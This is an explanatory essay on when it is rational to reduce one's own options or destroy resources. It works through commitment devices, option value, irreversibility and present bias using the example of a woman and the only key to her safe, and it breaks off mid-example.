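# When it is rational to reduce one's own options or destroy one's own resources

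## What it is to reduce one's own options

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of it concerns choices among options the agent already has, but a smaller part concerns acts that change which options the agent will have later. People lock savings away, delete accounts, cut off their own retreat, and sometimes destroy things they own. Suppose Ana owns a safe holding 10,000 dollars and has the only key. She is considering destroying the key, which would put the money out of reach for good because nobody can open the safe without it.

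Most people would call that foolish, and they would usually be right. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, grants that people generally want more money, more jobs to choose from and earlier rewards, and that at first sight nobody could have a motive for discarding options. But the chapter is about the exceptions, where having fewer options leaves a person better off. We need a few terms to ask whether Ana's case is one of them.

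### Options, menus and expected utility

An option is something an agent can do at a given moment. Ana's relevant options on Monday are to destroy the key or keep it. A menu is the set of options from which she will choose later. If she keeps the key, Friday's menu contains opening the safe and leaving it shut. If she destroys it, Friday's menu contains only leaving it shut. So on Monday she is choosing between menus. In *Preference for Commitment* (2017), the economist Mark Dean compares this to choosing a restaurant. The diner chooses between one that serves fish and burgers and one that serves burgers and salad, and picks a dish only after sitting down. An option-reducing choice is an act that removes options from a later menu or makes them more burdensome to take.

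The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preference as a comparative judgement: an agent prefers A to B when she finds A more desirable or more worth choosing. In the standard theory, her preferences must be complete, meaning that she can compare any two options. They must also be transitive, meaning that if she judges B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she does not prefer A to C. An agent who meets both conditions can rank a finite set of options from worst to best.

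When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough, because the agent also needs to know how much better one is than another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured this using gambles. Suppose "Ana has 10,000 dollars" has a utility of 1 and "Ana has nothing" has a utility of 0. The utility of 5,000 dollars is then the probability at which she would find a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars, and otherwise nothing, exactly as good as 5,000 dollars for certain. If that probability is three in four, 5,000 dollars has a utility of 3/4 for her. The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to the orthodox theory, she should prefer the act with the greatest expected utility.

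Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that thieves will steal the safe this week, and a neighbour offers 5,000 dollars today for the safe, its contents and the key.

- Keeping the safe: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- Selling it: 0.75

Ana should sell, even though keeping the safe is worth 6,000 dollars on average. If only money is at stake, destroying the key has an expected utility of 0, the lowest value on the scale.

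### Five things Ana could do

Talk of "giving something up" runs together several acts that have different effects on Ana's menu and on her means.

| Act | What Ana does | Can she open the safe next month? | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Hands the key to a bank that will return it in a year and not before | No | A year without access; she still owns the 10,000 dollars |
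| Attaching a penalty | Signs a contract to pay a friend 1,000 dollars if she opens the safe this year | Yes, at a price | 1,000 dollars, but only if she opens it |
| Destroying a resource | Burns 3,000 dollars of the notes and keeps the key | Yes | 3,000 dollars at once |
| Declining an option | Leaves the key in a drawer and the safe shut | Yes | Nothing |
| Doing herself lasting harm | Where the lock reads only her thumbprint, scars the thumb so that it never works again | No | An injury for life, as well as the money |

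Destroying the only key belongs in two of these rows because it removes the option of opening the safe and, for Ana, also destroys 10,000 dollars. A reason to do one is not necessarily a reason to do the other. If she only wants to stay away from the money until next year, the bank can keep it from her until then without destroying it. Anyone who defends destroying the key therefore has to say what it achieves that a milder act would not.

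Removing even a pleasant option can be worth paying for. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling says he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he would watch the late film if the set worked. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) gives Elster's formal definition of this kind of commitment, in which a person acts now so that her later set of alternatives is a proper subset of what it would otherwise have been. Elster adds that binding herself must be easier and less burdensome than doing the preferred thing later without the binding.

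Ana's key has a close parallel in rural Kenya, where Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, gave some members of savings clubs a locked metal box and its key, and gave others the same box while a programme officer kept the key. Savers without a key had to phone the officer, who opened the box at the shop once they had reached a health-savings goal. After six months, interviewers offered these savers the key, and three quarters of those who still had the box turned it down. Dupas and Robinson suspect that the refusals came partly from a habit of leaving things as they were, and not only from a strong preference for fewer options, since only 4 per cent of the people who had received a key from the start had given it to someone else to keep.

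A penalty, unlike outright removal, leaves the option available. If leaving a bill unpaid would cost Ana far more than 1,000 dollars, she can open the safe, pay her friend and settle the bill. The bank gives her no such way out. However, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, define a commitment device as an arrangement that restricts later choices by making some of them "more expensive, perhaps infinitely expensive", so removal is the extreme case of a penalty. They reserve the term for arrangements that people make to restrain their own later conduct. In wider use it covers any arrangement, made in advance, that removes or penalises some of one's later options, whatever the motive.

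It can be hard to see from the outside how large a penalty someone has attached to an option. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006) helped a Philippine bank offer accounts that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings amount they had chosen, except in the case of a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 202 clients who opened one, 167 also paid a small fee for a locked box to which only the bank had the key. The account came close to removing the option of early withdrawal, but the box was easy to break, so a client who wanted the coins faced little more than the price of a new box and some embarrassment.

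If Ana burns 3,000 dollars in notes, she can still turn the key to the safe on Friday and find the remaining 7,000. She loses whatever the 3,000 would have bought, so in a loose sense her later options shrink too. But burning the notes removes no particular act from those options, and it doesn't keep her out of the safe, so any benefit to her must have another explanation.

Declining an option does not remove it. Verbeek describes a man walking home past a bar where his friends will call him in for a drink. If he would rather be at home both now and when they call, he can just say no, and deciding beforehand makes no difference. The Kenyan boxes offer some evidence that declining can be enough. Over a year, the savers who held their own key spent at least 66 per cent more on preventive health products than a comparison group whom Dupas and Robinson had only encouraged to save, while the officer-held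 key had no clear effect. Dupas and Robinson attribute the difference to the disadvantage of not being able to reach one's money when something else comes up. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalise or eliminate alternatives may be unnecessarily indirect for an agent who can simply resolve not to take them.

Lasting harm to oneself may have nothing to do with reducing one's options. Schelling recalls a film in which a fisherman, his thumb caught in a giant clamshell as the tide rises, cuts it off. He loses his thumb but keeps his life, so the choice is easy to justify by expected utility, though Schelling wonders whether he would have drowned before doing the same. Ana's scarred thumb is harder to defend, because it achieves very little compared with handing over a key, and the harm will last long after the money has stopped mattering.

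### The act and the choice it prevents

Suppose Ana destroys the key to a safe on Monday, and she would otherwise have opened the safe on Friday. Whether destroying the key was rational is a separate question from whether opening the safe would have been. Both could be rational, because Ana might want different things on the two days and choose well each time, given what she wants that day.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe and hands over his gold. If the man gives in, the robber will probably kill the whole family to be rid of witnesses, but if he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that the threat is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while. Soon he is begging the robber to carry on, and no threat or torture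 can get him to open the safe. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He concludes that it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to lose it, even though acting on it is irrational.

Bryan and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell which of two conflicting choices is better for the person making them. In their example, a runner named Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training run and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Before the run she thinks running the whole way is worth the effort, but during the run she will think it isn't. Whether the contract benefits her depends on when she is better informed, and her choices alone can't settle that. She may know more about the pain while she is in it, since people remember pain poorly. Observers are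 not neutral either. Schelling, writing about people who set an alarm and then refuse to get up, points out that he writes only when he is awake, so nobody argues for the self that prefers to stay in bed.

If Ana destroys the key and falls ill a month later, she will wish she had the money. That alone does not make destroying it on Monday irrational, because she had to choose based on the probabilities she had at the time.

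### Two senses of "irrational"

People who call Ana irrational may mean that her act defeats her aims or that her aims are bad. If she wants the 10,000 dollars for a new roof but throws the key into a river because she is angry at the lock, she has failed by her own standard. If the money came from a father from whom she wants nothing, and she wants it gone, then throwing away the key gets her what she wants. A neighbour may still think her wish perverse, or tell her she should have given the money to a hospital.

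Decision theory in its usual form deals only with the agent's own aims. Schelling calls it "the science of choosing in accordance with one's existing preferences", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that its core requirements cannot be defended as general requirements for fitting means to ends. Whether or not she is right, wanting the wrong thing is a separate fault from failing to get what one wants.

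A person can fail by their own standard without losing their temper. Andreou's "Dynamic Choice" (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers the next one and the money. High settings are excruciating, and he would rather have stayed at 0 than end at 1,000 with a fortune. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up in a state he himself finds unacceptable. We can see that something has gone wrong without criticizing his liking for money or his dislike of pain.

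### The puzzle

Now suppose that Ana does want the money, sees her situation clearly, and wonders whether destroying the key could serve her own aims. If she keeps the key, she can still do everything on Friday that she could do without it, because she can leave the safe shut. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky states the general argument that extra options should not hurt a rational agent, because someone who is doing X and is offered something worse can always keep doing X. Yudkowsky limits this to highly idealised agents. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejects much the same argument, that an unwanted option does no harm because one need not use it.

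Even so, the argument has some force. Bryan and colleagues observe that a runner with standard preferences might at best be indifferent to Rachel's contract, and that a little uncertainty would be enough to stop her signing. She might, for example, twist an ankle at mile three, limp home and owe 1,000 dollars. Ana is in the same position. If she is certain never to open the safe, destroying the key gains her nothing, because she could keep it and never use it. If there is some chance that she will have good reason to open the safe, destroying the key makes her worse off.

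The answer depends on what the argument assumes about Ana, the people around her and the choices she will face. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true, so each needs to be examined separately.

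## Why keeping an option is normally worth something

The argument for keeping the key was that Ana can always leave the safe shut. We can turn it into a short proof and then see what the proof assumes.

### The proof

If one finite menu contains everything in another and something more, the best option in the smaller menu is also available in the larger one. The best option in the larger menu is therefore at least as good, so an agent who will pick the best option available does at least as well with the larger menu.

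On Monday, though, Ana may not know which option will be best on Friday. Suppose she will find out on Friday morning, before she chooses. Call each way the relevant facts might turn out a state, and write p(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of option a in that state. On Monday, the value of a menu M is then

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(a, s)

where "max" picks the best option in M for each state, and Σ tells us to add up the results over all the states. In every state, the best option in the larger menu is at least as good as the best option in the smaller one. Multiplying both by the same probability and adding up cannot reverse that, so the larger menu is worth at least as much on Monday. It is worth strictly more if there is even one state, with a probability above zero, in which an added option beats everything in the smaller menu.

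If Ana gets only a hint about the facts, the proof still works when we replace states with hints and use each option's expected utility given the hint. It also works if she has to pay for what she learns, because whatever she would investigate with the smaller menu, she could investigate with the larger one for the same fee and then make the same choice. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) describes agents who choose how much to learn and bear the cost, and larger menus are still never worse for them.

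### Kreps's condition and his weaker axiom

The proof starts from an agent's tastes and works out how she should rank menus. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) instead started from an agent's ranking of menus and asked what tastes could explain it.

His benchmark is an agent who knows what she will want. If she finds menu A at least as good as menu B (A ≽ B), she finds A exactly as good as the menu containing everything in either (A ~ A ∪ B). The best option in A is at least as good as the best in B, so adding B gives her nothing better to pick. According to Tyson's *Rationalizability of menu preferences*, Kreps showed that for finite menus, an agent meets this condition and has a complete and transitive ranking of menus exactly when she judges each menu by its best option.

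It follows that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. Suppose an agent who meets the condition strictly preferred a small menu S to a larger menu L that contains it. By the condition, S would be exactly as good as S and L combined. Since L contains S, the combined menu is L, so S would be exactly as good as L, which contradicts the strict preference.

However, sensible people can break the benchmark condition. In Dean's example, a person chooses now between menus of drinks for 1 March. Suppose a cold day and a warm day are equally likely, and the drink that suits the weather has a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 2. Cocoa alone and lemonade alone then each have an expected utility of 6, but a menu with both has an expected utility of 10. Adding lemonade to cocoa improves the menu, even though cocoa alone was already as good as lemonade alone.

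Kreps therefore studied a weaker axiom, preference for flexibility. Under this axiom, a menu is at least as good as every menu contained in it, but two menus together may be better than either separately. The theorem needs one more axiom as well: if adding B to A gains the agent nothing, then adding B to any menu that already includes A gains her nothing either. An agent who meets these axioms ranks finite menus as if by the formula

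V(M) = Σ max U(a, s)

where each s is now a taste she might turn out to have. This is the formula for Ana's Friday choice again, with the probabilities folded into the utilities. So a person who pays to keep options open behaves like someone who is unsure what she will want and expects to choose well once she knows.

We cannot tell from her ranking of menus which future tastes she has in mind. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) imagine someone who simply prefers longer menus, drawn from three possible items. Perhaps she foresees three moods, each of which gives a different item a utility of 2 and the others 1. Or perhaps each mood has a different favourite worth 2, a second choice worth 1 and a last choice worth 0. In both cases two items are worth more to her than one, and three more than two, so her ranking fits both accounts.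 Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by also asking her to rank menus that contain lotteries, such as an even chance of either of two items. Such a lottery can be useful to her on one account and useless on the other. If her future tastes all follow expected utility theory, we can work them out from her ranking of these menus.

In a later paper, Kreps reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, where the agent knows that her list of what might happen is incomplete. On that reading, Ana can reasonably prefer to keep the key even if she can't name an occasion when she would use it. She may be unsure about the world, about herself, or both. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) likewise says that a person may value flexibility because her tastes are uncertain or because she expects to learn a fact before she chooses.

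### The six conditions

We have assumed so far that an option has no effect on the agent unless she uses it. For most of their analysis, Dekel and colleagues drop the axiom that larger menus are never worse. They point out that an agent may want to commit herself for strategic reasons, suffer from temptation, or find a long menu hard to think through. Together, the assumptions in the proof give six conditions under which an extra option cannot make an agent worse off.

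1. Her later tastes are the same. On Friday, Ana will choose by the utilities that she uses on Monday to judge Friday's choice. A change of taste does no harm if she accepts it in advance, as someone choosing drinks accepts that she may want cocoa. It matters if she would rather the later taste did not get its way.
2. Options are free to hold and do not matter in themselves. Keeping the key costs no rent and carries no danger, and Ana is not tempted, worried or flattered by having it.
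3. No one reacts to the menu. Thieves, creditors and relatives act in the same way whether or not she can open the safe.
4. No relevant fact depends on a prediction of her choice. For example, nobody decided what to put in the safe by forecasting whether she would open it.
5. The plan that is best now stays best later. If Monday's best plan is to leave the safe shut on Friday, then leaving it shut is still best by her own reckoning when Friday comes. This can fail even if her taste for outcomes never changes, for instance if she ranks gambles by something other than expected utility.
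6. A best option exists. If an eccentric offers Ana any whole number of dollars she cares to name, she could always have named a higher one.

The formula relies on several of these assumptions. It uses the same probabilities for both menus, which would be wrong if thieves were more likely to visit a house with a working key. It also uses the same utilities on Monday and Friday, and it counts only the option she picks, which is right only if the other options have no effect on her.

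The need for a best option is easy to overlook because every finite menu has one. Tyson extends Kreps's benchmark to infinite menus, but in his main result every menu still contains a best option. He counts one menu as at least as good as another if, for each option on the second, the first has something at least as good. By that rule, the eccentric's endless menu is better than a short list of cheques. But Ana has to name a number, and the rule doesn't prevent her from naming one smaller than the largest cheque on the list.

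When a condition fails, the proof no longer guarantees that the larger menu is at least as good, but the larger menu may still be better. Anyone who recommends giving up an option has to show that the loss from that failure exceeds the option's value, which requires knowing that value.

### What Ana's key is worth

Suppose that Ana inherited the safe and doesn't know what is in it. With probability 0.3 it holds 10,000 dollars. Otherwise it holds papers that will leave her with debts costing 4,000 dollars if anyone opens it. To keep the sums in dollars, suppose also that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout. If she has to decide today, her choices are worth:

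- Opening the safe: 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 4,000 = 200
- Leaving it shut: 0

She would open it, and might conclude that the key is worth 200 dollars. But suppose the previous owner's lawyer will tell her on Friday, free of charge, what the safe holds. She can then open it if it holds money, and leave it shut if it holds debts:

- Learning first: 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 3,000

Now a neighbour offers her 2,000 dollars to destroy the key today. That is ten times her average gain from opening the safe now, but she should refuse, because her average gain from waiting is 3,000 dollars. She should accept only an offer above that amount.

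Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives formulas that divide the 3,000 into two parts. Ana would have 200 just from being able to open the safe later, even if she learned nothing. The other 2,800 comes from learning before she decides, and is the option value in the sense used here.

Waiting is worth 2,800 to Ana only because the lawyer can tell her what is in the safe before she opens it. If she could find out only by opening it, she would gain nothing by waiting, the key would be worth 200, and she should take the neighbour's 2,000. If the lawyer charges a fee, she should pay at most 2,800, because she can open the safe without the advice for an expected 200.

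The value of waiting also depends on how reliable the information is. Suppose Ana will get only a clue, which has an 80 per cent chance of being right whether the safe holds money or debts. If she opens the safe only when the clue suggests money, she expects 0.24 × 10,000 − 0.14 × 4,000 = 1,840 dollars, so the neighbour's offer is slightly better. If the clue is less than about 52 per cent reliable, she will open the safe whatever the clue suggests, so the clue is worth nothing to her.

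Her price also depends on her attitude to risk. In the earlier example, 5,000 dollars had a utility of 3/4 for Ana, on a scale where 10,000 had a utility of 1. On that scale, a 30 per cent chance of 10,000 has an expected utility of 0.3. If each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before, 2,000 dollars, which is two fifths of 5,000, must have a utility of at least two fifths of 3/4, or 0.3. She could then reasonably take the 2,000, even with the lawyer's news on its way. The proof shows only that the key's value to her is not negative, not how much sure money she should want for it.

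### Option value in land and investment

Economists came to option value through decisions much larger than Ana's. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of natural land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. A decision maker can develop a tract of land now or preserve it. If she preserves it, she can decide again in a second period, by which time she will know what each use is worth. If she develops it, she can never go back. The option value of preserving the land is

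E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over the possible states, and "develop" and "preserve" stand for the second-period benefits of each use. The first term is the average of the better use, chosen after she learns. The second is the better of the two averages, chosen before. In every state the better use is worth at least as much as either one, so its average cannot be lower than the average of either. For Ana the two terms are 3,000 and 200.

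An analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages before comparing the two uses leaves out the option value. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. The option has this value even for someone who does not dislike risk and cares only about averages.

The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result in 1974, which he called the irreversibility effect. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), a rational agent who expects more information before her future choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger tested this in an experiment, and their subjects' choices strongly supported it.

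Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms. Suppose a firm can spend 1,600 dollars on a factory that will make one widget a year forever and can never be resold. A widget sells for 200 dollars this year. From next year on it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now brings in 200 dollars this year and an average of 200 a year afterwards, which is worth 2,200 today. The expected profit is therefore 600 dollars, and by the usual rule the firm should build.

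If the firm waits a year, though, it can choose to build only if the price has gone up. The factory will then be worth 3,300 dollars, for a profit of 1,700. An even chance of getting that profit in a year is worth about 773 dollars today. Waiting is therefore worth 173 dollars more than building now, even though building now would be profitable. Dixit and Pindyck compare the firm's position to holding a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, and should count the loss as part of the investment's cost.

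Traeger shows that this measure and the environmental one can differ, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. If the firm waited a year without learning anything, its expected profit of 600 would shrink to about 545 in today's money. Learning the price adds about 227. The environmental measure is that 227, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the 173 left after subtracting the cost of delay. Ana loses nothing by waiting until Friday, so both measures are 2,800 in her case.

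The size of option values in practice is less clear. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, found few estimates for environmental decisions. In one study of forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied cost of giving up the chance to spend a year learning more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. With so few studies and such different results, uncertainty about the future is not enough reason to assume that an option is valuable.

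### When an option is worth nothing, or less

Suppose the safe holds debts of either 4,000 or 1,000 dollars, and Ana doesn't know which. Either way, she is better off leaving it shut, so nothing she could learn would make her use the key. She should accept even one dollar to destroy the key. Graham-Tomasi (1985) makes the general point in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* that the prospect of learning does not affect a decision if nothing one could learn would show it to be wrong.

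An option can still be valuable even if, in every state, some alternative is better. In the example of the safe that may hold 10,000 dollars, suppose an insurer offers to open it on terms that would give Ana 6,000 if it holds money and cost her 500 if it holds debts. If she knew it held money, she would do better to open it herself, and if she knew it held debts, she would do better to leave it shut. She therefore loses nothing by giving up the insurer's offer if the lawyer is certain to tell her what the safe holds before she chooses. But if she has to choose without knowing, the offer has an expected value of 0.3 × 6,000 − 0.7 × 500 = 1,450, far more than the 200 she expects from opening the safe herself. An option can be discarded without loss if one particular alternative is at least as good in every state.

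The insurer's offer also affects what the lawyer's news is worth. Learning the facts raises Ana's expected gain to 3,000 whether or not she has the offer, from 1,450 with it and from 200 without it. Giving up the offer therefore makes the news more valuable, but only because it lowers her expected gain without the news.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, finds that removing options makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent's prior beliefs, only if all the removed options or all the remaining ones were already dominated. Destroying the key makes information less valuable, because knowing what is in the safe is then no use to Ana.

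An option can be worth less than nothing if it is costly or dangerous to keep. If Ana must pay a bank 1,200 dollars to look after the key until Friday, keeping it is worth only 1,800, so she should take the neighbour's 2,000. If the bank charges more than 3,000 and she has no cheaper way of keeping the key, she should get rid of it even if she gets nothing for it.

Danger works in a similar way. Suppose there is a probability q that a burglar will find the key before Friday and open the safe, taking any money and leaving Ana with any debts. Keeping the key is then worth (1 − q) × 3,000 − q × 0.7 × 4,000, or 3,000 − 5,800q. If q is 0.2, this comes to 1,840, and she should accept 2,000. If q is above about 0.52, the value is negative, and she should destroy the key even if nobody pays her. This is rational on ordinary grounds, because holding the key now carries a risk and can leave her worse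 off.

### Why irreversible destruction is suspect

Graham-Tomasi describes a charge that a planner could add to the cost of an irreversible act so that someone who ignored the chance to learn would still decide correctly. The charge equals the expected loss in the states where that person would later want to undo the act. There is a 0.3 probability that the safe holds money, in which case Ana would want the key back and would have lost 10,000 dollars. Her charge for destroying the key is therefore 3,000 dollars, the same as the lowest price she would accept.

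Giving up an option is a much smaller loss when the act can be reversed. If Ana could have a new key cut for 100 dollars, destroying the old one would cost her only 0.3 × 100 = 30 dollars on average, and the neighbour's 2,000 dollars would be well worth taking. Destroying the only key is expensive because she can't correct the mistake. This reason for keeping an option is strongest in the case of staying alive, since death ends every later choice.

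Arrow and Fisher treated option value as a reduction in the net benefits of development, so a sufficiently valuable development should still go ahead. Similarly, if the neighbour offers Ana 3,500 dollars, she should destroy the key, even though she will regret it if the safe turns out to have held 10,000.

Waiting is not always the cautious choice either. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on controlling emissions cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait and learn. But warming continues while governments wait, and it may be irreversible too. A comparison of acting and waiting therefore has to include the irreversible losses that each may cause.

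Henry's effect also has limits when an agent can choose how far to commit, as a developer can choose how much of a forest to clear. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it fails for agents with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. Such an agent may commit more today even though she expects to learn more tomorrow. Ana's choice is simpler because she can only destroy the key or keep it, so she only has to compare 3,000 dollars with what she would get for destroying it.

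She would rarely be justified in setting that figure at zero, because a key that is free to keep may still prove useful. She can destroy it as easily on Saturday as on Monday, so showing that she may eventually want it gone does not justify destroying it sooner. Anyone who advises her to destroy the key before the lawyer calls has to either say what she would lose by waiting, such as an offer that expires on Tuesday, or show that one of the six conditions does not hold for her.

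## Restricting a later self with different preferences

The first of the six conditions was that Ana will choose on Friday using the same utilities she uses on Monday to judge that choice. Many people expect not to meet this condition. A man who plans to save next month's pay may expect to spend it once he has it. If he is right, being able to spend the money harms him by his present standards, because he will use an option he now wants to leave unused.

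The standard example is Homer's Ulysses, whom Jon Elster made the central figure of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. Without the last instruction, he could talk them into untying him. He gives up no more than he has to, since wax in his own ears would have kept him just as safe but prevented him from hearing the song.

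### Strotz on plans that people abandon

The economist Robert Strotz brought the problem into economics with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with lines from this scene. Strotz asks whether someone who makes the best plan for spending a fixed sum over time will follow it if everything turns out as they expected. He concludes that they generally won't.

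A person's preferences can change over time because of how they discount the future. Strotz imagines looking forward to a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches. But if he cares less about the champagne because it is far off, he will care more as the day gets closer, and may then prefer it to things he had ranked above it.

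Someone who discounts future years for their distance will still keep to his plans if the rate is constant. Suppose he gives each year 90 per cent of the weight of the year before. In 1956 he gives 1958 90 per cent of the weight of 1957, and he still does when 1957 comes, so he divides his money between the two years as he had planned. Strotz proves that a constant rate is the only kind of discounting for distance that guarantees this. He suspects that most people are born with a different kind, which gives too much weight to the near future, and that upbringing trains many of them out of it.

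Someone who foresees that he will abandon his plan can precommit, by making the departure impossible or attaching a penalty to it. Or he can practise what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan he would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz precommitted by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He says people who precommit should expect to regret it later, at least for a while, because otherwise they would not have needed to do it. So if Ana locks her safe and later regrets it, her regret may only mean that she predicted her own behaviour correctly.

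### Present bias and the safe

Economists now usually describe this pattern with a simpler formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. At date t, an agent values what she will get from then on at

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + …]

where u(t) is the utility she gets at date t. The number δ discounts each further period by the same proportion, as in Strotz's harmless case. The number β is an extra discount on everything that does not happen now. An agent whose β is below 1 has present bias.

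Suppose Ana has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. At date 0 she decides what to do with the key. At date 1 she could open the safe and spend the money, which would give her 6 units of utility at once. If she leaves the money alone, she gets 10 units at date 2. At date 0, her options are worth:

- Spending at date 1: 0.5 × 6 = 3
- Leaving the money until date 2: 0.5 × 10 = 5

At date 1, they are worth:

- Spending now: 6
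- Leaving the money until date 2: 0.5 × 10 = 5

At date 0 she wants to leave the money, but she will spend it if she can. Locking the safe until date 2 gives her 5 instead of 3, so the lock is worth 2 to her now.

Impatience alone would not give her a reason to use the lock. If β were 1 and δ were 0.5, she would rank spending above saving by 3 to 2.5 at date 0 and by 6 to 5 at date 1, so she would spend the money, as she had wanted to from the start. Present bias makes the lock useful only if it is strong enough, which in this example means a β below 0.6. If β were 0.7, saving would be worth 7 to her at date 1 and spending 6, so she would save without the lock.

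Destroying the only key would also deprive her of the 10 units at date 2, so it is worth 0 to her, less than the 3 she gets by doing nothing. Destroying the key makes sense only if she can still get the money later, for instance because a locksmith could open the safe at date 2 but no sooner, or if she would be better off never having what is inside.

The whisky could be an example of this. Suppose drinking it would give her 6 units of benefit at date 1 and 8 units of harm at date 2. At date 0 she values drinking at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, but at date 1 she will value it at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so she will drink. Destroying the key at date 0 is therefore worth 1 to her, if she will never have a harmless use for the whisky.

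If the safe holds money, a penalty for opening it can replace a lock. At date 1, Ana prefers spending to saving by only 1 unit, so any fine that costs her more than that will deter her. If she is sure what will happen at date 1, the fine costs her nothing, because she will never pay it.

### The price of a lock in an emergency

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. If Ana locks up her money to avoid misusing it, she also loses the chance to put it to good use.

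Suppose there is a probability p that an emergency will occur at date 1, in which case spending the money would be worth 20 units. If she leaves it alone, she still gets 10 at date 2. Her choices at date 0 are then worth:

- Keeping the key: p × (0.5 × 20) + (1 − p) × (0.5 × 6) = 3 + 7p
- Locking the safe: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Locking is better only if 3 + 7p is less than 5, so p, the chance of an emergency, must be below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The lock gains her 2 on an ordinary day but loses her 5 in an emergency, so a fairly rare emergency is enough to rule out a lock that would otherwise clearly be worth having.

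A fine is less risky than the lock. If Ana has to give up 2 units whenever she opens the safe at date 1, she will leave it shut on an ordinary day, since 6 − 2 is less than 5, but she will open it in an emergency. At date 0 the fine is worth p × (0.5 × 18) + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 + 4p. This is better than the lock whenever an emergency is possible, and better than no restriction if p is below 2/3.

A bank that could recognise an emergency and let her in without charge would be better still. This arrangement would be worth 5 + 5p, which is more than keeping the key is worth unless an emergency is certain. The emergency exceptions in the Philippine savings account described earlier came close to this, but a bank can only make exceptions for emergencies that a client can prove.

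Many of Ana's reasons for opening the safe will also be stronger than those of an ordinary day but weaker than an emergency. If spending would be worth 8 units one day, a fine of 2 would not stop her, because 8 − 2 is more than 5, although at date 0 she would rather have waited for the 10. With a fine of 5, she would open the safe only when spending was worth more than 10, as she would wish at date 0, but she would also pay 5 in every emergency. To choose a sensible fine, she needs some idea of how often each sort of day occurs.

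### Sophisticated, naive and partly naive agents

So far we have assumed that Ana knows what she will do at date 1. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees her later choices and plans around them, while a naive agent wrongly expects to follow her present plan. Both may be equally biased, but a naive Ana sees no point in a lock because she expects to leave the money alone anyway.

Knowing about present bias does not remove it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone has to write a report that takes more effort with each day of delay. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and that any effort feels twice as large on the day itself (a β of 0.5).

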